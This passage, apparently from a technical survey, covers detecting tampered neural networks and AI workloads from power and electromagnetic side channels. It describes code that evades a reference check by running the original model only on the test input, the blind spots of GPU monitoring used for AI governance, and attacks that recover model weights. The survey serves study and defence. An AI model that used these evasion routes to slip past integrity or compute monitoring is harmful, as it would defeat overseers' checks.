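2. If it still differs, restore the temperature, supply voltage and sensor settings of the reference recording and repeat the test. If the trace matches, the conditions were the cause.
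3. If not, reload the model and its code from a trusted copy. If the trace matches after this, something stored on the device had changed.
4. If reloading doesn't help, run the trusted copy on another chip that has its own reference. If that chip passes, the original chip or its measuring equipment is probably faulty. If it fails as well, the copy may not be the version that the references came from.

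Code could evade Michscan by running the original model only on the reference input. Such code would also pass step 1, and the operator would wrongly blame the input.

Step 3 can show that the stored model or code had changed, but not whether a person or a fault changed it. Reloading erases the evidence, so an operator with access to the memory should copy it first, then compare the copy with the original to see which bits differ. A few scattered bits would suggest a fault and a retrained layer would suggest a deliberate change, but an attacker could make the damage look accidental by flipping only a few bits.

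## What can be read from the power of a data-centre GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre performs so many operations at once that its supply current shows only their combined effect. Researchers have used this current to tell whether a GPU is training a language model or running one, and whether the model is reading a prompt or writing an answer. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the current can reveal that a model's weights have been altered.

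### Thousands of clock cycles in each wave

On a simple microcontroller, a multiply-accumulate takes at least one clock cycle. The A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, can perform up to 156 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports clock speeds of up to 1,410 MHz on an A100. At that speed, the GPU's peak rate is about 110,000 multiply-accumulates per cycle. An analyst who could predict only one of these operations, with the rest unrelated to it, would need about 110,000 times as many traces as if it ran alone.

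The circuit board also smooths the current. A cable brings power to the board, where converters lower the voltage to about 1 volt for the chip. Capacitors near the chip supply most of the current for any sudden demand, and the cable recharges them more gradually. A burst of activity lasting a few clock cycles therefore barely changes the current in the cable, while one lasting several milliseconds can show up clearly.

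Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in the supply wires of an H200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, with a Rogowski coil. The coil wraps around the wires, and a changing current in them induces a voltage in it, so the method doesn't require cutting the supply line to insert a resistor. A steady current induces no voltage, and the probe also misses variations slower than about 34 Hz.

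A trial recording at 100 million samples a second contained little signal above 1 MHz, and in the main recordings of inference, 99.6% of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz. One period at 20 kHz lasts 50 microseconds, or 70,500 clock cycles at the A100's 1,410 MHz. The H200's clock speed is of the same order. In 50 microseconds, an A100 can perform nearly 8 billion multiply-accumulates, about as many as a language model with 8 billion weights needs to process one token (a word or part of a word). Paul and Zuzak, by contrast, sampled their microcontroller at least 1.3 times per clock cycle, although their filter then discarded most of that detail.

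The signal may change so slowly because each stage of the computation can last for milliseconds, and not only because the board smooths it. Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure how much each cause contributes.

A data-centre server also usually groups prompts from several users into a batch, so that it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. A checker who wants to repeat a reference input must therefore control the whole batch, because other users' prompts change the data and, if their lengths differ, the timing. Batch size can also affect the GPU's clock speed. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a language model on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, in which monitoring software reported 2,565 MHz with 32 prompts in a batch and 2,865 MHz with 128.

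### Why prefill and decode look different

Single operations can't be distinguished in the GPU's total power, but the larger stages of a program can. A language model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the network.

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each. An imaginary GPU can read 2 trillion bytes of memory a second and perform 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second:

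| Stage | Time to read the weights | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 1,000 tokens | 8 ms | 53 ms |
| Decode, one token | 8 ms | 0.05 ms |

In prefill, the GPU uses each weight 1,000 times after fetching it, so the speed of its arithmetic units sets the pace. In decode, it uses each weight once per pass, and the arithmetic units spend more than 99% of the time waiting for memory. Batching 32 requests raises the arithmetic for each decode pass to 1.7 milliseconds, which is still much less than the time needed to read the weights. (The calculation leaves out other data that the GPU has to read, such as stored results for earlier tokens.)

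Prefill therefore produces sustained heavy computation, while decode repeats a memory-heavy pattern for every token. In this example the pattern repeats at most 125 times a second, slow enough to measure with a probe on the supply cable. Horvath and colleagues could count the generated tokens from recordings of a GPU's electromagnetic field, in which the first token always took longer than the others.

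### Separating training from inference

Gargiulo and Kulp wanted to give an inspector a way to tell what a GPU is doing without trusting its operator's software. They recorded 930 five-second traces on a single H200. The traces covered 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights, and 25 other conditions, including sorting, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle.

Training and inference both start with a forward pass, which runs the input through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight affects the error, and an update, which changes the weights. The update mainly moves data in and out of memory, so the current becomes quieter for a while.

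The classifier used two random forests, each a large set of decision trees that vote. Its input was 30 features of each trace, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how regularly the activity repeated. The first forest decided whether the GPU was running an AI model, and the second then separated training from inference. The classifier chose correctly among training, inference and other work 97% of the time on models absent from its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

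The classifier didn't depend on fast measurements. It was still 95% accurate with only 1 in 256 of the samples, or about 38,000 a second. Disguising the work lowered some detection rates.

Each inference trace consisted of repeated forward passes over sequences of 512 tokens and did not include decode, the stage in which a chatbot writes its reply. The batch size was the same as in training, so it could not be used to tell the two apart.

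A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that the accuracy would carry over to other models and recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a similar classifier on new recordings made to the same design. The classifier misclassified every five-second window of prefill from a smaller language model as training. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers made this mistake in 2.4% of the windows, and another, trained on additional data, made it in all of them.

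### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson's main method is closer to the reference checks used on microcontrollers. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and an inspector records the current while that work runs. Later, the inspector looks for anything that differs from the recordings. Building the detector requires no examples of forbidden work.

The experiment used one H200 and a language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and leaving the GPU idle. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and fitted an isolation forest to them. This algorithm repeatedly splits the windows at random values of randomly chosen features, and gives a window a high score if only a few splits separate it from the rest. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of only decode and idle time.

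With a complete reference, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. On a later test day, it flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, it flagged 100% of prefill windows. With prefill included, it flagged 1 in 170, though it had learned from those same windows.

The prefill result is good evidence that prefill and decode leave different patterns in the supply current. It also means an inspector needs a recording of every kind of work the operator declares. A company that serves many models under varying demand would have much more to record than Kimpson did.

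An incomplete reference can also make the detector too lenient. In one test, Kimpson fitted the detector to decode alone but set the threshold with recordings of both decode and idle time. The idle windows differed so much from decode that the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786. The detector then missed all 188 stretches of training that the complete version had caught, and it raised no alarms on declared work. Kimpson suggests periodically testing the detector with work it should flag. Testing with known training exposed this fault immediately, because the complete version flagged 100% of it and the faulty one only 0.17%.

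An alarm means only that the work differs from what was declared. Training and ordinary non-AI computation received similar scores, so they couldn't be told apart by score. Kimpson used the same model throughout, so the results don't show what would happen if someone replaced its weights.

### How long a GPU reference lasts

Kimpson recorded decode on several days, which gives some evidence of how stable a reference is. Over five runs, the complete detector flagged 5 of 850 decode windows, all at the very start of a run. But three of the five runs were also used to build the reference, so the detector was partly tested on its own reference data.

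Kimpson also built smaller references, each from about four minutes of a single run. On average, they flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. These references used few recordings and a different alarm rule, so 29% is not an estimate of how often a well-built detector would fail. But the rise from 11% to 29% suggests that conditions changed between days, and Kimpson recommends recording references over several sessions.

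Idle time varied more than decode. The complete detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% on the day after. An idle GPU draws little current, so small disturbances make up a larger share of the signal. Kimpson also recorded without filtering out frequencies too high for the sampling rate, which affected idle recordings far more than training recordings.

The detector monitored less than half an hour of decode on the test day and raised no alarms. With so little data, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about six an hour, which would be far too many for continuous use.

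### How matrix values change power

Data flow also affects a GPU's power. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024) measured an A100 multiplying pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, changing only the numbers in them. Average power varied by up to 38%, although run times within each number format differed by only microseconds.

The GPU drew less power when the values in the matrices had similar bits, were sorted, or included many zeros. Changing the spread of random values around zero made little difference. Gregersen and colleagues found the same trends on two other data-centre GPUs, the older V100 and the newer H100, but weaker ones on an RTX 6000 workstation card. They suspect that the number of bit flips explains the differences in power but have not confirmed it.

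An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured a 159-watt difference in power between random matrices and matrices with a single repeated value. Power depended more on how much the values changed from one row or column to the next than on the values themselves, as the Hamming distance model predicts.

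Data values can also affect timing. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the random matrices in that experiment drew 67% more power than the constant ones and ran about 4% slower. The random matrices brought the GPU close to its power limit, where GPUs lower their clock speed to prevent damage. *FinGraV* (2024), a study of GPU power over short intervals, reports such a slowdown during the first few runs of a large matrix multiplication. To avoid this effect, Gregersen and colleagues chose matrices small enough not to slow their A100 regularly.

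The number format affects a GPU's energy use much more than the values do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that changing the values altered the energy per operation on an A100 by a factor of up to 1.88, while changing the format altered it by a factor of 13.5. A company that secretly replaced a 16-bit model with a cheaper 8-bit version might therefore be easier to detect than one that changed some of the weights. Total energy alone would not identify the cause, because fewer operations that each use more energy can add up to the same total.

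These experiments compared extremely different matrices, such as one of random numbers and one that repeats a single number. The weights of a model before and after retraining are much more alike. Even with such different matrices, each value has a tiny effect on the power. If changing all 8.4 million values in a pair of matrices shifts the power by 100 watts, and each value contributes equally, then one value accounts for about 12 microwatts. Gregersen and colleagues saw readings shift by up to 10 watts when their program moved to another machine, which they attributed to differences between chips. On the same assumptions, about 840,000 values would have to change to cause a shift of that size.

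Gregersen and colleagues measured average power, but a Rogowski coil does not record a steady current, so it would miss part of even a large effect. If new weights raised the power by a constant amount, the recording would not show the increase. It could reveal the new weights only through differences in how the current varies over time.

### Recognising an architecture

In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues tried to identify the architecture of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from the power and temperature readings that NVIDIA's software provides. They took seven readings a second for two minutes on an A40, another data-centre GPU, while a model ran repeatedly. They collected 100 traces of each model and trained a neural network on 80% of them.

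The classifier identified which of four families a language model belonged to with an average accuracy of 89%. Within a family, it always identified the right version. One family had four versions, with 6 to 24 layers in each half of the network, and another had two versions, with 12 and 24 layers. Running other programs on the GPU at the same time reduced the accuracy only slightly.

At seven readings a second, each reading covers some 200 million clock cycles, so the classifier can't have followed individual layers. Larger models simply use more power for longer and heat the chip more quickly. To keep the starting conditions equal, Chaudhuri and colleagues let the GPU return to 28°C before each recording. A GPU in a busy server would not normally have such a pause.

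The classifier also chose only among models it had already seen. This is useful for recognising a popular published model, but weaker than working out an unknown design. Two models from different families had the same number of layers and attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another). If the classifier told them apart, it may have used other differences in design, so the results are not evidence that it could recognise a model by its weights.

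### Detecting single weights from radio signals

Electromagnetic measurements can reveal much finer detail because the signal doesn't have to pass through the board's converters and capacitors. Horvath and colleagues placed a small probe directly over the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano, a board for devices such as robots. They took 20 billion samples a second, or about 22 per clock cycle, while the GPU ran a small image network. They recovered all 288 weights of the network's first layer.

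They did this by making use of the GPU's parallel design. Its matrix units multiply the same weight by 16 different inputs at once and overwrite 16 sums with the results. Earlier attacks predicted the power of one of these and treated the others as noise. Horvath and colleagues added up the predictions for all 16:

P = Σ HD(old sumᵢ, new sumᵢ)

They then ranked possible weights by correlation, as in an attack on a microcontroller. Recovering a weight took roughly 100,000 traces, or about 10,000 in one example that combined three moments when the GPU used the same weight. The attack depended on choosing inputs that were mostly zero, so that only one unknown weight affected each sum. An outsider can't choose such inputs for a language model, which converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer.

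A second experiment used an antenna placed 25 centimetres from an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. A single weight in the first layer stayed fixed in one set of runs and took random values in the other. After 300,000 traces, a t-test showed a difference between the two sets.

This is the closest published result to detecting an altered weight on a large GPU, but it should be read with some caution. The timing of the traces varied, so Horvath and colleagues aligned them at several different points and combined the results. Each extra alignment makes it more likely that a result will cross the threshold by chance. They also filled the batch with 32 copies of the same prompt, which repeats the effect of the weight 32 times.

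They then tried to recover individual weights from a metre away, through glass, using 2 million traces. Even when they assumed that seven neighbouring weights were known, the correct value ranked first out of 5,106 candidates for only one weight, and fifth and twelfth for two others. They do not consider the method practical yet. The antenna recorded a band around the GPU's clock frequency that a coil on the supply cable cannot pick up, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same result from supply current.

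### Workloads, architectures and weights

Recognising a workload, an architecture and a particular set of weights are separate tasks, and the evidence for each comes from a different kind of measurement:

| Task | Evidence | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the kind of work | Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson | Supply current |
| Recognise a known architecture | Chaudhuri and colleagues | The GPU's own power and temperature readings |
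| Detect or recover single weights | Horvath and colleagues | Electromagnetic field |
| Detect altered weights | No published test found | Supply current |

A classifier that recognises inference won't necessarily detect that a model has been altered. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier gave inference on 17 different models the same label, and it worked on unfamiliar models because it relied on what all the models had in common. Retraining normally leaves the order of operations unchanged, so such a classifier should give the altered model the same label too.

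Altered weights could still affect the control flow in some cases. If they make the model write a longer answer, decode lasts longer. Some language models also send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and altered weights could change which ones it goes through. A checker could look for such changes, but nobody seems to have tried this with supply current.

Operators who can read a model's weights can check them more directly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes running the check on the GPU itself, so that it can be repeated frequently, including after the weights are loaded into memory. This does not help an outsider who distrusts the operator's software.

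A proper test of supply current would need the same controls as a test on a microcontroller, including reloading the original model between altered ones. It would also have to keep the prompts, batch size and answer length fixed. It would have to cover several GPUs and alterations of several sizes, from a few changed weights to a fully retrained model. A probe that also records the steady current would capture the changes in average power that matrix values are known to cause.

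## Why hiding a model's secrets weakens the check

A user who can check a model from its power traces has nearly everything needed to copy it. Michscan requires a resistor in the supply line, a way to record traces and the ability to choose the input. Correlation power analysis (CPA) can recover the weights with the same equipment. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that smart cameras, drones and similar devices are often physically accessible, so an outsider may be able to attach a probe too. An owner who wants to prevent copying therefore has a reason to reduce the leakage that the user's check depends on.

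An attacker varies the input and looks for power use that correlates with a guess about the weights, while a checker repeats one input and looks for any change in power use from the reference. Some defences disrupt both methods, but others may mainly stop the attacker.

### Hiding

Hiding leaves the program's values unchanged but makes their effect on power harder to find. The simplest way to do this is to add circuits that switch at random. If they triple the standard deviation of the noise, any comparison of averages needs nine times as many traces. This may be a bigger problem for a checker who wants an answer after five runs than for an attacker who can record for a week.

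Mikulec and colleagues tested shuffling, a defence that changes the order of the steps in each run. Their neuron performs 784 multiply-accumulates, so a changed weight is processed at any given moment in only one run in 784. The average difference at that moment shrinks by a factor of 784, so a point-by-point t-test needs at least 784², or about 615,000, times as many traces as it would without shuffling. Adding up the readings across the loop restores the full difference but includes the noise from all 784 steps, so the test still needs about 784 times as many traces. An observer who learns the order can undo the shuffle, so *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a shuffling algorithm designed to resist side-channel analysis.

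Balanced circuits are designed to draw the same power for all data. Dual-rail logic, for example, represents each bit with two wires that carry opposite values. It resets both to 0 before each step, so exactly one wire rises whether the bit is 0 or 1. Real wires never match perfectly, so power still varies slightly with the data, and enough traces can reveal the difference.

### Masking

Masking splits each value into random shares and processes them separately. For an 8-bit weight w, the chip draws a new uniformly random byte m on each run and processes m and w ⊕ m instead of w. XORing the two shares recovers w.

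Each bit of m is 1 half the time, and so is each bit of w ⊕ m, whatever w is. Both shares therefore have a mean Hamming weight of 4, which gives no information about w.

But the shares are still related. Where w has a 0, the shares have the same bit, so together they contain either no 1s or two. Where w has a 1, the shares have opposite bits and together always contain exactly one. If both shares affect the same power reading, the total number of 1s has a mean of 8 for every weight. Each 0 in w adds 1 to the variance, which is therefore 8 − HW(w), where HW(w) is the Hamming weight of w:

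| Weight | Binary | Mean 1s in each share | Mean of the sum | Variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 00100011 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 37 | 00100101 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| −93 | 10100011 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Comparing average readings (first-order analysis) cannot distinguish these weights, but comparing variances (second-order analysis) can distinguish −93 from the other two. If the chip handles the shares at different moments, the analyst subtracts the average from each reading and multiplies the results. The mean product is 2 − HW(w)/2, in units of one bit's effect squared, so it gives the same information about the weight.

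Second-order analysis needs many more traces than first-order analysis. Suppose each 1 adds 6 millivolts on Mooney's microcontroller and the noise is 1.63 millivolts. Without masking, changing the weight from 35 to −93 adds a single 1, which a t-test detects with about three traces in each set. With masking, the change reduces the variance of the reading from about 183 to 147 square millivolts, which takes about 1,350 traces per set to detect. When noise dominates, doubling it multiplies the number of traces needed by four for a first-order test and by 16 for a second-order test.

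Designers can make second-order analysis fail by using three shares. However, *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) notes that the overhead of masking grows quadratically with the number of shares.

### What a masked chip would still reveal to a checker

No published study appears to have tested a reference check on a masked neural network, and Michscan's experiments did not include one. The likely effects on the check are therefore inferred from how masking works.

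If a chip masks its weights and everything it computes from them, comparing average traces should no longer reveal changes to the weights. Clean traces would also match one another less well, because the random shares differ in every run. A checker could compare variances instead, but five runs give far too rough an estimate of a variance, and 1,350 runs take over 22 minutes at one inference a second. Changing a weight to a value with the same Hamming weight, such as from 35 to 37, would also leave the variance of the fetch unchanged.

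Changes to the code or architecture should remain visible, because extra steps lengthen the trace whatever random numbers the chip uses. Shuffling reorders the steps without changing how many there are. Defences that insert random delays or skip steps may hide such changes, because they make the timing of clean runs vary too.

If Michscan's results come mainly from small timing differences, masking might affect it less than this reasoning suggests.

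### MaskedNet

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) built what they describe as the first neural network hardware with masking against power analysis. Their design, first described in 2019, was a binary digit classifier on an FPGA, with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The chip splits each input pixel a into a random number r and the difference a − r. It computes the weighted sums of the random numbers and of the differences separately, and the two results add up to the weighted sum of the original pixels.

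Subtracting a random number r from a pixel value a creates a leak that ciphers usually avoid. Cipher arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so the difference is as random as r. A neural network needs the true difference, which can be negative, and its sign reveals something about the pixel. If r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, a − r is positive about 78% of the time when a is 200 but only 20% of the time when a is 50. Dubey and colleagues computed the sign bit with dual-rail logic, but could still distinguish its two values after 40,000 power traces.

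They then attacked the design with its random numbers switched off and on:

| Attack | Random numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Off | Succeeded with about 200 traces |
| First-order | On | Failed with 100,000 traces |
| Second-order | On | Succeeded with about 3,700 traces |

Masking blocked the first-order attack, but a second-order attack needed only about 18 times as many traces as the first-order attack on the unmasked design. The board had little noise, and a noisier device would widen this gap. The first-order attack's failure at 100,000 traces is weaker evidence of protection for the adder than for some other parts of the design, because an earlier attack on weights in the unprotected adder had already needed 40,000 to 45,000 traces.

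The masked version took 7,248 clock cycles per image instead of 3,192, or 2.3 times as many. It used 55,508 lookup tables instead of 20,296, or 2.7 times as many. The abstract gives factors of 2.8 for time and 2.3 for area, which appear to be swapped.

MaskedNet splits the inputs and intermediate values but not the weights, so a checker could still be able to detect a changed weight. If a network with 8-bit weights used the same approach, a weight of 0 would give a product of 0 for every random share, while a weight of 1 would give a product with four 1 bits on average. An attacker who doesn't know the random shares can't predict the power in each run, but a checker who compares averages might still see the change. Dubey and colleagues did not test this, because their attacks tried to recover weights instead of comparing two models.

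Parallel hardware may have a similar effect. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) puts the theoretical limit for extracting weights from a chip's total power at about 15 units working on the same input. It describes masking as unnecessary above that limit, unless an attacker can measure the electromagnetic field close to individual units. A checker who repeats the input doesn't need to separate the units, because an altered weight still shifts the total power. This inference also needs to be tested by experiment.

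### Defences for newer hardware

Compute-in-memory chips do arithmetic inside the memory that stores the weights, which saves energy but doesn't remove the leakage. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) describes a study in which power traces from such hardware could, under specific conditions, reveal a network without access to the stored weights.

In *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2026) first attacked an unprotected compute-in-memory design and then tested two defences. Their "Balanced Obfuscated-path" design needs less area and runs faster, while their "Glitch Aware" design protects better against advanced attacks. Glitches, which are brief, unwanted switches that occur before a circuit's inputs settle, can undermine masking by momentarily combining the shares. Either defence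 would probably also make altered weights harder to detect, because a checker has little to compare when a circuit draws similar power for all weights.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, protected Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator with hardware that users cannot change. They trained several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, and chose one version of each layer at random for every inference. With two versions per layer, the largest t-statistic in the second layer of a digit classifier fell from 312 to 101 over 100,000 electromagnetic traces. In the first layer it fell only from 155 to 152, because most of the leakage there came from the input.

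Using eight very different versions brought t below the usual threshold of 4.5 for most of the second layer. But that test used only 20,000 traces, and a t of 4.5 would grow to about 10 with 100,000. Even the two-version network took 3.4 times as long to run and needed 2.3 times as much storage.

With this defence, repeating an input no longer repeats the computation. Two layers with eight versions each give 64 combinations, and five runs can cover at most five of them. If someone alters one version of a layer, there is about a 51% chance that none of the five runs will select it. The accelerator still processes the versions it doesn't select and multiplies their contribution by 0, so some sign of the change might remain. Kurian and colleagues did not test whether a checker could find it.

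### Why random skipping failed

MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to avoid the overhead of masking by randomly skipping some of the unimportant input pixels while always processing the important ones. An attacker then doesn't know which weights have contributed to the running sum, and the same weight appears at different times in different traces.

Casalino and colleagues found that the trace shows which pixels the program skips. The program uses branches to decide what to do with each pixel, and the three possible outcomes (important, unimportant but processed, and skipped) produce patterns of different lengths and shapes. The attack proceeds as follows:

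1. Find the power pattern for each outcome.
2. Use the patterns to label every step in each trace.
3. Set the skipped pixels to 0 in the recorded inputs, so that the predicted sums match those the chip computed.
4. Cut out the important steps, join them together and run CPA on the result.

The test used a Cortex-M4 microcontroller and a layer of five neurons. Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version. They targeted seven weights in each neuron, of which five were important, and assumed they already knew the earlier weights when attacking each one. With 50,000 traces, ordinary CPA recovered 3 of the 25 important weights, while the new method recovered 24. The new method also recovered all ten unimportant weights, because the processor leaked information about each one while handling the next.

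Even without the branches that check importance, an attacker could find the important pixels by looking for those the program never skips. If the program skips unimportant pixels half the time, the chance that it processes a particular unimportant pixel in all of ten runs is 1 in 1,024.

A checker could use the same patterns to realign the traces and compare the important steps with a reference, in which case the defence would hinder neither the check nor the theft.

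### Ways to check without exposing the weights

An owner could provide a checking mode that only the user can switch on. After the user enters a key, the chip would stop using random numbers, and its traces would repeat again. This would require the owner's cooperation and a lock that an attacker can't bypass. It would also expose the weights to the user, and in the licensing arrangement that Paul and Zuzak consider, the owner wants to stop the user from copying the model.

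The owner could limit the exposure by allowing only one fixed input in this mode, since CPA normally relies on varied inputs. But a convolutional layer multiplies each weight by hundreds of different pixels in a single image, so one input might be enough for CPA. Altered code could also detect the fixed input and run the original model on it.

Another option is to put the sensor inside the chip and have it report only whether the trace matches. This hides the trace from the user, but someone with a probe can still measure it. If the chip uses masking to prevent that, the internal sensor also measures randomised power. The design would need to preserve the leakage at the sensor while suppressing it at the power pins, perhaps with a voltage regulator in between. The user would also have to trust whoever built the sensor.

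Access to the sensor's readings would need strict control. Rajabzadeh and Jahanian (2026), in *Information Leakage Mitigation to Protect the Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a sensor inside an FPGA to recover a 16-bit weight from 20,000 to 50,000 power samples, without physical access to the chip. They report that a defence adding about 6% to the circuit's area made the attack eight times harder. If that means eight times as many samples, an attacker would need 160,000 to 400,000, which may still be practical. Paul and Zuzak suggest that cloud providers could offer customers sensor readings for integrity checks, but detailed readings might also help customers steal the model.

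Cryptographic attestation checks a model without power measurements. Protected hardware calculates a hash of the model and its code, then signs the hash with a secret key stored on the chip. The user compares the hash with one the owner has published. This check reveals no weights and works equally well on a masked chip. Attestation requires suitable hardware, a trustworthy manufacturer and protection for the signing key. Attackers may target the key with power analysis, but masking a short key adds far less overhead than masking millions of weights.

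A hash taken when the model loads cannot reveal a change made afterwards. According to Paul and Zuzak, the protections that large cloud providers offer, such as model signing and container checks, have the same gap because they mainly cover the period before deployment. Repeating the hash narrows the gap for stored weights and code, but it still misses faults that leave the memory unchanged, such as a skipped instruction.

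Attestation could verify a masked device's weights, and a power check could verify the steps it executes. The two checks together would still miss a brief fault that corrupts a masked value without changing the timing.
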